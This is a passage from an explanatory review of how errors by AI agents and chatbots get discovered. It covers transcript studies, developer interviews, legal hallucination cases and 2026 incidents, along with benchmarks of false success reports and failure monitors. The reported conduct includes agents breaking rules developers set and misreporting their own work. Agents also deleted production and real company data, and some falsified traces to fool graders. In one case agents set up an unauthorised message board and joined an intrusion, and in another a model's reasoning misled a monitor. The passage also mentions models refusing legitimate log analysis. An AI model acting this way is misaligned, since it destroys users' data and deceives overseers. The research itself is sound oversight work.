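GPT-5.4 was given each session whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each suspected episode, it wrote a description and quoted the messages that supported it. This produced 29,896 candidates. The researchers read 100 of them and found two recurring mistakes. The model sometimes flagged agent behaviour that the developer had not minded, and sometimes relied on facts that were not in the log. For example, it might report that an agent had skipped a task when the log didn't show every file edit.

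The same model then checked every candidate for these flaws, which left 16,118 episodes, or 54%. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. They also searched 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated the coverage at 1.77 on average, where 2 meant the model had missed nothing.

The model also labelled the form, cause, damage and resolution of each episode. On samples the experts labelled too, it matched them 96% of the time on whether the conversation showed a resolution, 84% on the form of the error, 72% on its cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. The damage figures therefore need the most caution.

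### What developers objected to

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule or limit the developer had set | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
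| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes involved more than one form of error.

Developers can often tell that an agent has broken a rule without studying the code, because they set the rule themselves. Many violations were minor, such as when an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop. In one of the worst, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password, and the agent's changes replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data. The agent then prepared changes that would have deleted the store again. The developer realised this from an error message.

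Developers often discovered that the agent had misread a request when they tried the result. One developer asked for a long list to be split into pages, but the agent made it scroll endlessly, which the developer noticed when looking for a way to reach the next page. In 44% of such episodes, the original request had left out something important.

Developers also discovered inaccurate agent reports by using the software. One developer asked an agent to recheck whether a task was complete, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the new feature, which failed because the database lacked a column. Rereading the agent's report would not have exposed this false success.

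How common such reports appear depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues found roughly one for every six sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two analyses cover different sets of sessions and probably use different definitions.

In 90.5% of episodes, the error only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In another 8.4%, it caused damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues argue that developers often deal with errors themselves before the errors spread. This is plausible, but many of the errors may have been minor, and the transcripts would not show damage that appeared after the session.

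The transcripts show a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. The outcome of the others is unknown, partly because developers report failures more often than they confirm that a repair worked. Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% required the developer to correct the agent explicitly. The developer took over the work in another 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

That last figure leaves out errors that agents fixed before the developer objected, so it doesn't measure how often agents repair their own errors overall. In the *LH-Bench* tests, which counted errors whether or not anyone complained, agents corrected 70% of them. In the transcripts, once an error had reached the developer, the agent usually needed the developer's help to fix it.

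### Code editors and the command line

Developers objected less often on the command line (0.051 episodes per message they sent) than in code editors (0.132). Broken rules made up a larger share of the command-line episodes but were less frequent per message. Multiplying the shares by these rates gives roughly 2.5 broken rules per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors. For faulty code, the figures are about 0.4 and 3.0.

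Command-line agents may have written better code, especially since more of their sessions came from later months, when models had improved. Their users may also have noticed fewer faults because they saw less of the code. Developers in editors can fix small faults by hand without mentioning them, but that would lower the editor figure, so it can't explain why the figure is higher.

Damage caused by command-line agents was more likely to reach beyond the code being edited than damage caused by editor agents. About 1 in 170 command-line episodes damaged something outside the project, such as a cloud service, compared with about 1 in 700 editor episodes. These estimates are based on only about 50 cases. The two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work, so the setting itself may not explain the gap.

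The overall rate of episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving broken rules rose in both settings. The share involving inaccurate reports also rose overall, but the increase was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

### Errors that nobody mentions

This evidence is limited mainly because it counts an episode only if the developer objected. It omits errors that nobody noticed and errors that developers fixed without objecting. The table's ranking therefore partly reflects how easy each error is to notice. The 17.8% figure may greatly understate how common faulty code is, since programmers left 61% of the silent defects unrepaired in the experiment that planted them. Episodes may have become less common over time because agents improved or because developers checked less.

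SWE-chat links each session to the code developers saved, which gives a second sign of what they rejected. In the September 2026 release, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced remained in the saved version. Developers discarded about 30%, and the agent itself had rewritten most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 samples of discarded code, and 92 did not reappear in any form.

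Discarded code was not necessarily wrong, since developers may try an idea and drop it, and some of the surviving code was incorrect. When agents wrote nearly all of the saved code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the agents may have served these users better, or that the users may have checked less. The higher rate of security weaknesses in code written almost entirely by agents gives some support to the idea that users checked less.

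The first release, in April 2026, reported a survival figure of 44.3%. The newer release has more than three times as many sessions and a different mix of agents, so the rise does not show that agents improved by that much. SWE-chat also misses sessions where the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public project. If such sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

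The finding that developers push back in about 46% of prompts relies on labels from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model agreed with people on whether a prompt was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases. Its instructions also counted a change of mind as an objection, such as when a user decides to skip the tests after all, so some of the 46% are not responses to agent errors.

Developers objected especially often, at 74%, to work on visual interfaces, where they can see the result on the screen. This fits the idea that people object most to errors they can see, though some of the objections are probably about taste.

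### How often chat users correct a model

The closest counterpart for chat comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with several exchanges contained user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, including 34 from WildChat. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in conversations, and most of it was negative.

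These figures look similar to the 46% for coding agents, but negative feedback here includes rephrased questions and requests for more detail. Someone who asks for labels on a chart may want an addition, not a correction. The automatic count of 485 may also be too low. When Liu, Zhang and Choi ran the earlier paper's prompt on GPT-4o-mini, the model detected only 27% of the feedback that people had labelled.

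Unlike Tang and colleagues, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used models to look for failures whether or not the user reacted. They examined 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found failures in 63%. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no sign of a problem, so Tang and colleagues' definition would have excluded these conversations. In another 12% the user reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to only some of the failures.

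Users may have noticed some of the failures counted as invisible. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so a user who spotted the error and left looks the same as one who believed the answer. Among conversations with several exchanges, the invisible share fell to 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Two models agreed on 94% of them, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

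Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. Failure rates dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But this test included no user replies, so it could hardly have shown users reacting to failures.

Potts and Sudhof (2026) show in *A paradox of AI fluency* why counts of complaints can mislead. They had a model rate how skilfully people used AI in about 21,000 conversations.

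| Users | Conversations with a failure | Failures that were visible | Conversations with a visible failure (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 64% | 59% | 38% |
| Least skilled | 24% | 12% | 3% |

Partly because they attempted harder tasks, skilled users had failures more often than less skilled users, though less than three times as often. They were also much more likely to complain about a failure, so counting only complaints would suggest they had about 13 times as many bad conversations. The link between skill and complaining is partly circular, because the model rated people as skilled partly for assessing answers critically.

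The same problem affects the coding transcripts. If one session in a project contained an episode, the next session had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% otherwise. The agent may have kept making the same errors, or some developers may complain more than others.

Among the common subjects in WildChat, software development was also the one most strongly linked with visible failures. Developers can test an answer, and many know enough to dispute it. People who use agents for less familiar or less testable work may notice fewer errors than the developers in these transcripts.

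### Why developers check some things and not others

Interviews can explain habits that are only partly visible in transcripts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The paper describes four forms of oversight.

First, developers set limits beforehand. Some maintained detailed instruction files or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did, which is consistent with how often agents broke rules in the transcripts.

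Next, developers drafted plans with the agent, corrected them and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They put effort into planning to avoid repairs later.

The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at its logs usually skimmed them. Some suspected trouble only when a run took unusually long. When they found an error partway through, their attempts to redirect the agent often failed. One developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

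The SWE-chat records fit this account. Claude Code's median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which left users little to watch. Interruptions often came just as the agent finished planning. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning stage made up 0.1% of all calls in SWE-chat, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

In the interviews, developers talked mostly about reviewing the code later. They found the agent's code hard to check because they had not written it. After each repair, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer read and approved every line of code that fed into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

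To keep this work manageable, they took four shortcuts:

- They trusted the plan. If it looked right, they assumed that the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They trusted passing tests. One thought that good enough tests would make it unnecessary to read the code at all.
- They skimmed the agent's summary, its stated reasons or the names of the functions it had added.
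- They deferred to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Developers who check only an agent's plan, summary or tests can miss errors that appear in the transcripts. The agent may break a rule while carrying out a sound plan, or its summary may claim work it hasn't done. Tests can also be wrong. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 when the code correctly returned 1936. The developer found the mistake because the test failed, but the test would have passed if the code had contained the same mistake.

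One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents this way helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, since checking every action could take more time than the agent saves. But the developers could not know how often their shortcuts failed, because they knew only about the errors they found.

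Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before agents could handle many of the longer tasks they do now. Live monitoring may matter more when a run lasts for hours.

Wu and colleagues surveyed a larger and more varied group of developers. Much as in the transcripts, these developers reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Most thought agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The developers were also asked what would make them give agents more freedom, and more than half of the responses mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions or a way to undo them.

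### How organisations check the agents they deploy

Organisations that build agents for other people can decide in advance how often someone checks the work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on 86 systems in regular use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

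These teams often accepted a less capable agent to get more control. Some released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and more people were available to supervise. Even when an agent served outside customers, an expert often made the final check.

With frequent reviews, an agent takes fewer steps before someone notices an error, but ten steps can still mean a long wait. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work without anyone waiting for the result, and some ran requests in hourly or overnight batches.

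Pan and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their own networks and events in Berkeley, and every survey question was optional. The data dates from April to November 2025. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates for all deployed agents.

The survey shows how often people were supposed to check, but not how many errors they caught. A team that relies on human reviewers can't count the errors those reviewers miss unless someone independently checks the agent's work or the consequences are noticed later.

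## Incidents: how real errors were discovered

Published incidents include only errors that someone found, so they are a skewed sample of all errors. They still show who noticed each error, how long that took and which records let people work out what went wrong.

### Invented legal citations

Many errors in court filings begin with a person asking a chatbot for supporting cases. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers in New York filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In June, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements to the court about the citations.

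The error surfaced because a filing goes to an opponent, who gains from finding a mistake, and to a judge, who has to rule on it. Either can look up a cited case in published court records without the chat transcript or even the name of the tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US decisions involving lawyers and AI-invented material, and only 117 of them named the tool.

That count comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were using AI, and judges and opponents had also learned to check for errors, but the figures don't separate these two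 causes. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

The database doesn't record who first noticed each error, so the usual view that opponents and judges find these errors is based on individual cases and on how courts work. The database also omits fake citations that lawyers catch before filing, and a lawyer who finds one later may not disclose it. In a 2023 Colorado case, the lawyer found the problem before the hearing, did not tell the court and then falsely blamed an intern.

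A fake citation is also unusually easy to prove. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI also makes arguments that subtly hurt the client, which looking up the cited cases may not expose. In an Oregon case, a corrected filing omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, which the court called a coverup.

### Two deletions

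In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent nevertheless deleted the app's production database, the live data the app relied on.

Lemkin discovered the deletion when another part of the app stopped working. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him as saying, "I caught it when our batch processing failed". Before he pressed the agent for a reason, he said, it had claimed that its tests had passed. He had been working with the agent for nine days, so the deletion went unnoticed for at most nine days and probably much less.

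The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted on the Spanish blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered it. A user who believed the agent's claim might have given up on data that still existed.

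Much of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's screenshots, in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation, which may not be the real cause. However, Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. The company then separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system. These changes make a deletion less likely and easier to reverse, but they don't help anyone notice one sooner.

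In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records during a security test at Anthropic. The test scenario involved a fictional company with the same name, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model recognised that the company was real but continued. In two of four runs, it did so because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Nobody at Anthropic depended on the deleted records, so nothing broke there. The company found the case on 24 July in a review of old traces. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but did not mention a deletion. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic either missed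 this in its first reading of the traces or left it out of the first report. The traces allowed a second, slower reading, which screenshots of a chat would not have allowed.

### Eight weeks in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly summary of notes, and sends the results as chat messages. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the system had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal, even though it had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks.

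Wu sorted the incidents into five classes according to how each error escaped notice.

| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Time unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | Malformed text stopped the monitoring script for 7 days |
| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
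| Software drops an error or strips out its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A used-up quota reached the user as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| A model or program turns an error into believable output | 4 | Hours to weeks | Error messages became an analysis of a crisis that never happened |
| Someone skips a step, or the diagnostic tools are blind | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

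In the invented crisis, a logging fault put error messages where the assistant stored findings from its notes. A model then looked for themes in this material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a normal digest. Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models and data, and the story was unrelated to the real intrusion there in July. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The digest looked fine, whereas an empty one would have shown the user that something was wrong.

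The 60-day backup failure lasted so long partly because the operating system was denying access to the diagnostic tools as well as the backup. The tools returned nothing, and the software recorded this as "normal". Wu tested and rejected six explanations before the operating system's audit log showed the denials.

A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, through reactions such as "this digest looks shallow". This is compatible with the experiments in which people accepted most plausible errors, because a person can miss most errors on any one reading and still make most of the discoveries if nothing else is checking the output. Wu also knew what the output should look like, saw the same kinds of message repeatedly and set aside half an hour a week to examine them. Even so, discovery was often slow. A weekly review that presented leftover headings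 as its findings passed casual inspection for weeks.

Wu also concluded that the daily automated audit would have prevented none of the first 15 incidents, though it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the problem was in something no check had ever covered. Wu added new checks after each incident, and judged that in 13 of the 15 cases these would largely stop the same kind of failure from recurring.

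The zero is less damning than it sounds because the study left out any failure that the automated checks stopped beforehand. The 87% is also a judgement, and nobody outside the project reviewed it. Claude helped to build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. The explanation still makes sense, because a check can cover only what its author thought of. A narrow repair may not prevent even a known mistake from recurring. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others.

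Checks can also fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 of them ran no code for months but reported success each time. Wu discovered this by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that its check did not react. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a similar test for human reviewers, in which errors are planted for them to find. The test is easier to justify for software, which doesn't lose trust in the system. A model that reviewed the previous day's messages also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it wrongly reported that some text had been cut off.

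### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In several 2026 incidents, agents taking security tests reached the real systems of other organisations. The conditions were unusual because the models had been told to attack a target and ran without their normal safeguards. But the companies kept far more detailed records than most users do, so it is possible to tell when someone could have noticed the problem.

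In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for most of the warning signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response were not aware of the message board |
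| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' message board | Staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage that the agents' activity had caused | They rebuilt the affected service, which erased the message board, and tests resumed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It published a warning without knowing whose agents were responsible |
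| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | It told Hugging Face and disclosed its role the next day |

OpenAI's staff and software detected the agents misbehaving at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face began, but staff did not recognise what the evidence meant. Five programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly failed to recognise a defect that their own tests had exposed. At OpenAI, the evidence was also spread across teams. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

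Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and looks for connections between them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 log entries in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so they switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

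*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation that used OpenAI's records. The investigators spent six days at the company, mainly examining events between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their two main records were around 1,300 traces, which included the models' private reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they had set up without permission.

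Having both records mattered because neither was complete. The report, which Redwood Research (Greenblatt's employer) also published, estimates that the traces covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The traces gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the traces contained entries that the agents had falsified to make cheating look like a proper solution, because they wrongly believed that a grader would read the traces. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

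The investigators also could not read all of this, since a single trace often contained millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). They relied on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that no one caught for some time. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace they were reading. Wijk and colleagues are therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

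OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. The review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through the review. Anthropic had kept the traces all along, and it acknowledges that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review would have revealed the problem sooner.

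The first search also missed a case because the AI agent used to find relevant traces overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. In August, while preparing traces for METR, staff found these runs and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's summary indicates that the model had tried to abort its task before it broke into outside systems. That attempt might have alerted someone watching live.

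Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces. Simple software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is weak evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar one.

Reading the traces did not settle why the models had acted as they did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the outside systems were part of a simulation, basing this on Claude's written reasoning. By September, the company had rerun parts of the traces with altered evidence and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief. It regretted having relied so heavily on the model's own account. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old traces, the monitor also missed the malicious package case because it accepted the model's reasoning that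 nothing was real.

### How long discovery took

| Case | What exposed the error | Time to discovery | What the AI had said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers looked for the cases | Two weeks after filing | The cases were real |
| Replit's deletion | Another process failed | Nine days at most | Its tests had passed |
| Wu's 22 incidents | Usually a person reading the output | 13 hours to 60 days | Often a normal-looking message |
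| Hugging Face intrusion, noticed by the victim | AI-assisted monitoring | Within five days | Nothing to the victim |
| Hugging Face intrusion, traced by OpenAI | A security alert and investigation | Nine days | Some agents falsified parts of their traces |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A review that another company's disclosure prompted | Three to four months for the earliest | In most runs, that the targets belonged to the exercise |
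| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff collecting traces for an outside review | About seven months | It had tried to abort the task |

Errors were found most quickly when someone needed the result, as Lemkin did, or had a reason to distrust it, as the airline's lawyers did. Discovery was slowest in Anthropic's tests, where the models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and nobody was using what they produced. Wu's longest failure fits the same pattern, since people rarely look at a backup until they need it. These times do not show that agent errors generally take longer to find than chat errors, because the incidents differ too much and a chatbot's invented court case would also stay hidden for months in a document that nobody challenged.

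The chat and agent errors differed more in what had already happened when someone noticed them. The airline's lawyers objected to the invented cases while these were still only text in a brief, before the judge had ruled on the motion. Lemkin noticed the deletion after the data had gone from the live database. He recovered the data because a copy existed. Without one, discovering the error earlier would have mattered much more.

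### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how common such errors are. Charlotin warns that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database does not cover all fake citations, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. According to freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, five or six new decisions were appearing each day in the first half of 2026, faster than the maintainers could record them.

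Anthropic's first review comes closest to giving an incident rate. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But the review missed a set of runs, looked for only one kind of serious event and covered only security tests, so it doesn't show how often an agent working for an ordinary customer changes the wrong file.

Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such events systematically. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A small business whose agent corrupts a customer list has less reason to publish the error and may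 not have kept the trace.

The times to discovery have a related bias, which Wu acknowledges. Failures that are still hidden are missing from the record, and these may include the ones that stay hidden longest. Anthropic's fourth incident would have been missing too if the company had not prepared its traces for an outside investigator. Estimating how many errors stay hidden would require state checks on a random sample of finished runs, including those that look successful.

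## Benchmark tests of agents' reports and of automated error-finders

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, can count errors that an incident record would miss because nobody noticed them. Software checks the outcome of every run, whatever the agent says about it. The tasks are artificial, but they let researchers measure how often agents report their own failures and how often other software catches the failures they don't report.

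### Whether agents admit that they failed

The largest count of false successes comes from Advani, who analysed 9,876 customer-service runs from the public benchmark tau2-bench. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, played the agent, and another model played the customer. After each run, a state check compared the database with the one a correct solution would have produced, and 1,730 runs failed this check.

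Advani then sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. It counted as an honest failure if the agent admitted a problem or transferred the customer to a person, and as ambiguous if the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

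| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know instead what share of such messages are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11% of the claims in the airline tasks and 12% in the retail tasks would be false. The shares would be higher if some successful runs ended without such a claim.

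The telecom figure may be low because the customer can check the outcome, for example by changing a phone setting and seeing whether it works, much as a chat user can try out advice. If so, letting people see the outcome would prevent most false reports without changing the model.

However, the 3% is just 15 runs, and there are other possible explanations. Fault-finding on a phone may lead more readily to a transfer to a technician, which counts as an honest failure. Some of the phrases used for labelling, such as "your reservation", suit airlines and shops better than phone repairs, so the labels may miss some telecom cases. But missed cases can't explain the whole gap, because counting every ambiguous telecom run as a false success would raise the share only to about 21%. A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the result and once with one who can't.

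False success also varied widely by model. It made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking the database.

Advani's other 1,879 runs come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents do tasks in simulated apps for music, shopping and payments. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on how they phrase a message. All the runs had failed the state check, but the agent had recorded a success in 75.8% of them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the count leaves out two agent designs that recorded a success every time they finished, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The differences between apps may be more lasting. The false-success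 share was 94.5% in Spotify tasks and 65.2% in Amazon tasks. Amazon tasks require concrete actions such as placing an order, and Advani suggests that a failure to act is harder to hide there.

Newer agents still fail often enough for their reports to matter. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated versions of 35 real services, such as Gmail and Stripe. The best combination of model and surrounding software, GPT 6 Astra with OpenHands, completed 70.0% of the tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the agent made the right changes in the services and, where the task called for one, gave an accurate final message. Some tasks depended on a detail that only the user knew, such as a preferred time for dinner, and in 29.5% of attempts at these tasks the agent never asked the user for anything.

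### What agents say when a tool returns nothing usable

Advani's counts don't show what causes false reports. One possible cause is a tool that responds without providing the information the agent needs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,024 questions about data in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or the number of items in stock. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, according to its description.

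The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a false value or a false reason for not answering in 10.2% of cases when its standing instructions were neutral. The rate was 14.1% when they told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 24.7% when they were the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Most of these responses gave a false value. The rest declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist.

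The count of false values includes answers that repeat the tool's garbled output, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". A person in a chat would probably question such an answer, but in an agent run the same text might go straight into a file or the next tool call.

With the 14.1% prompt, the rate depended heavily on whether the tool marked its response as an error.

| What the tool returned | Marked as an error | False value or false reason |
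|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| Empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | No | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | No | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | No | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | No | 45.3% |

Kraishan's planted faults and the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues also showed that agents handle explicit errors better than silent ones. Truncated data was the worst fault for Kaynar's agents but the mildest unmarked fault in this test, where the cut came before the requested value and the answer was plainly missing. A cut that leaves part of the data in place may be more dangerous, because the agent can still answer from what remains.

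Sethi and colleagues then instructed the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Asking the model to check the tool's output without writing a status line reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the prompt has to name an acceptable alternative to answering. With CrewAI's prompt, the instruction also reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on subjects the researchers had not used to choose it.

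Ordinary software can read the status line, so the instruction makes some silent errors visible. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time. When it omitted the line, it fabricated a value in nearly half of cases, so a missing line is also a warning sign.

However, every question in the test came with unusable data, so the test didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model write FAILED when the data was fine, which would matter in everyday use. The main experiments used a single model from 2025, although three others showed similar effects from the original prompts. Another Gemini model did the labelling, and a person checked only 30 of its labels.

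### Whether software can tell that a run failed

When an agent doesn't report a failure, a monitor has to detect it from other evidence. Researchers often score such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

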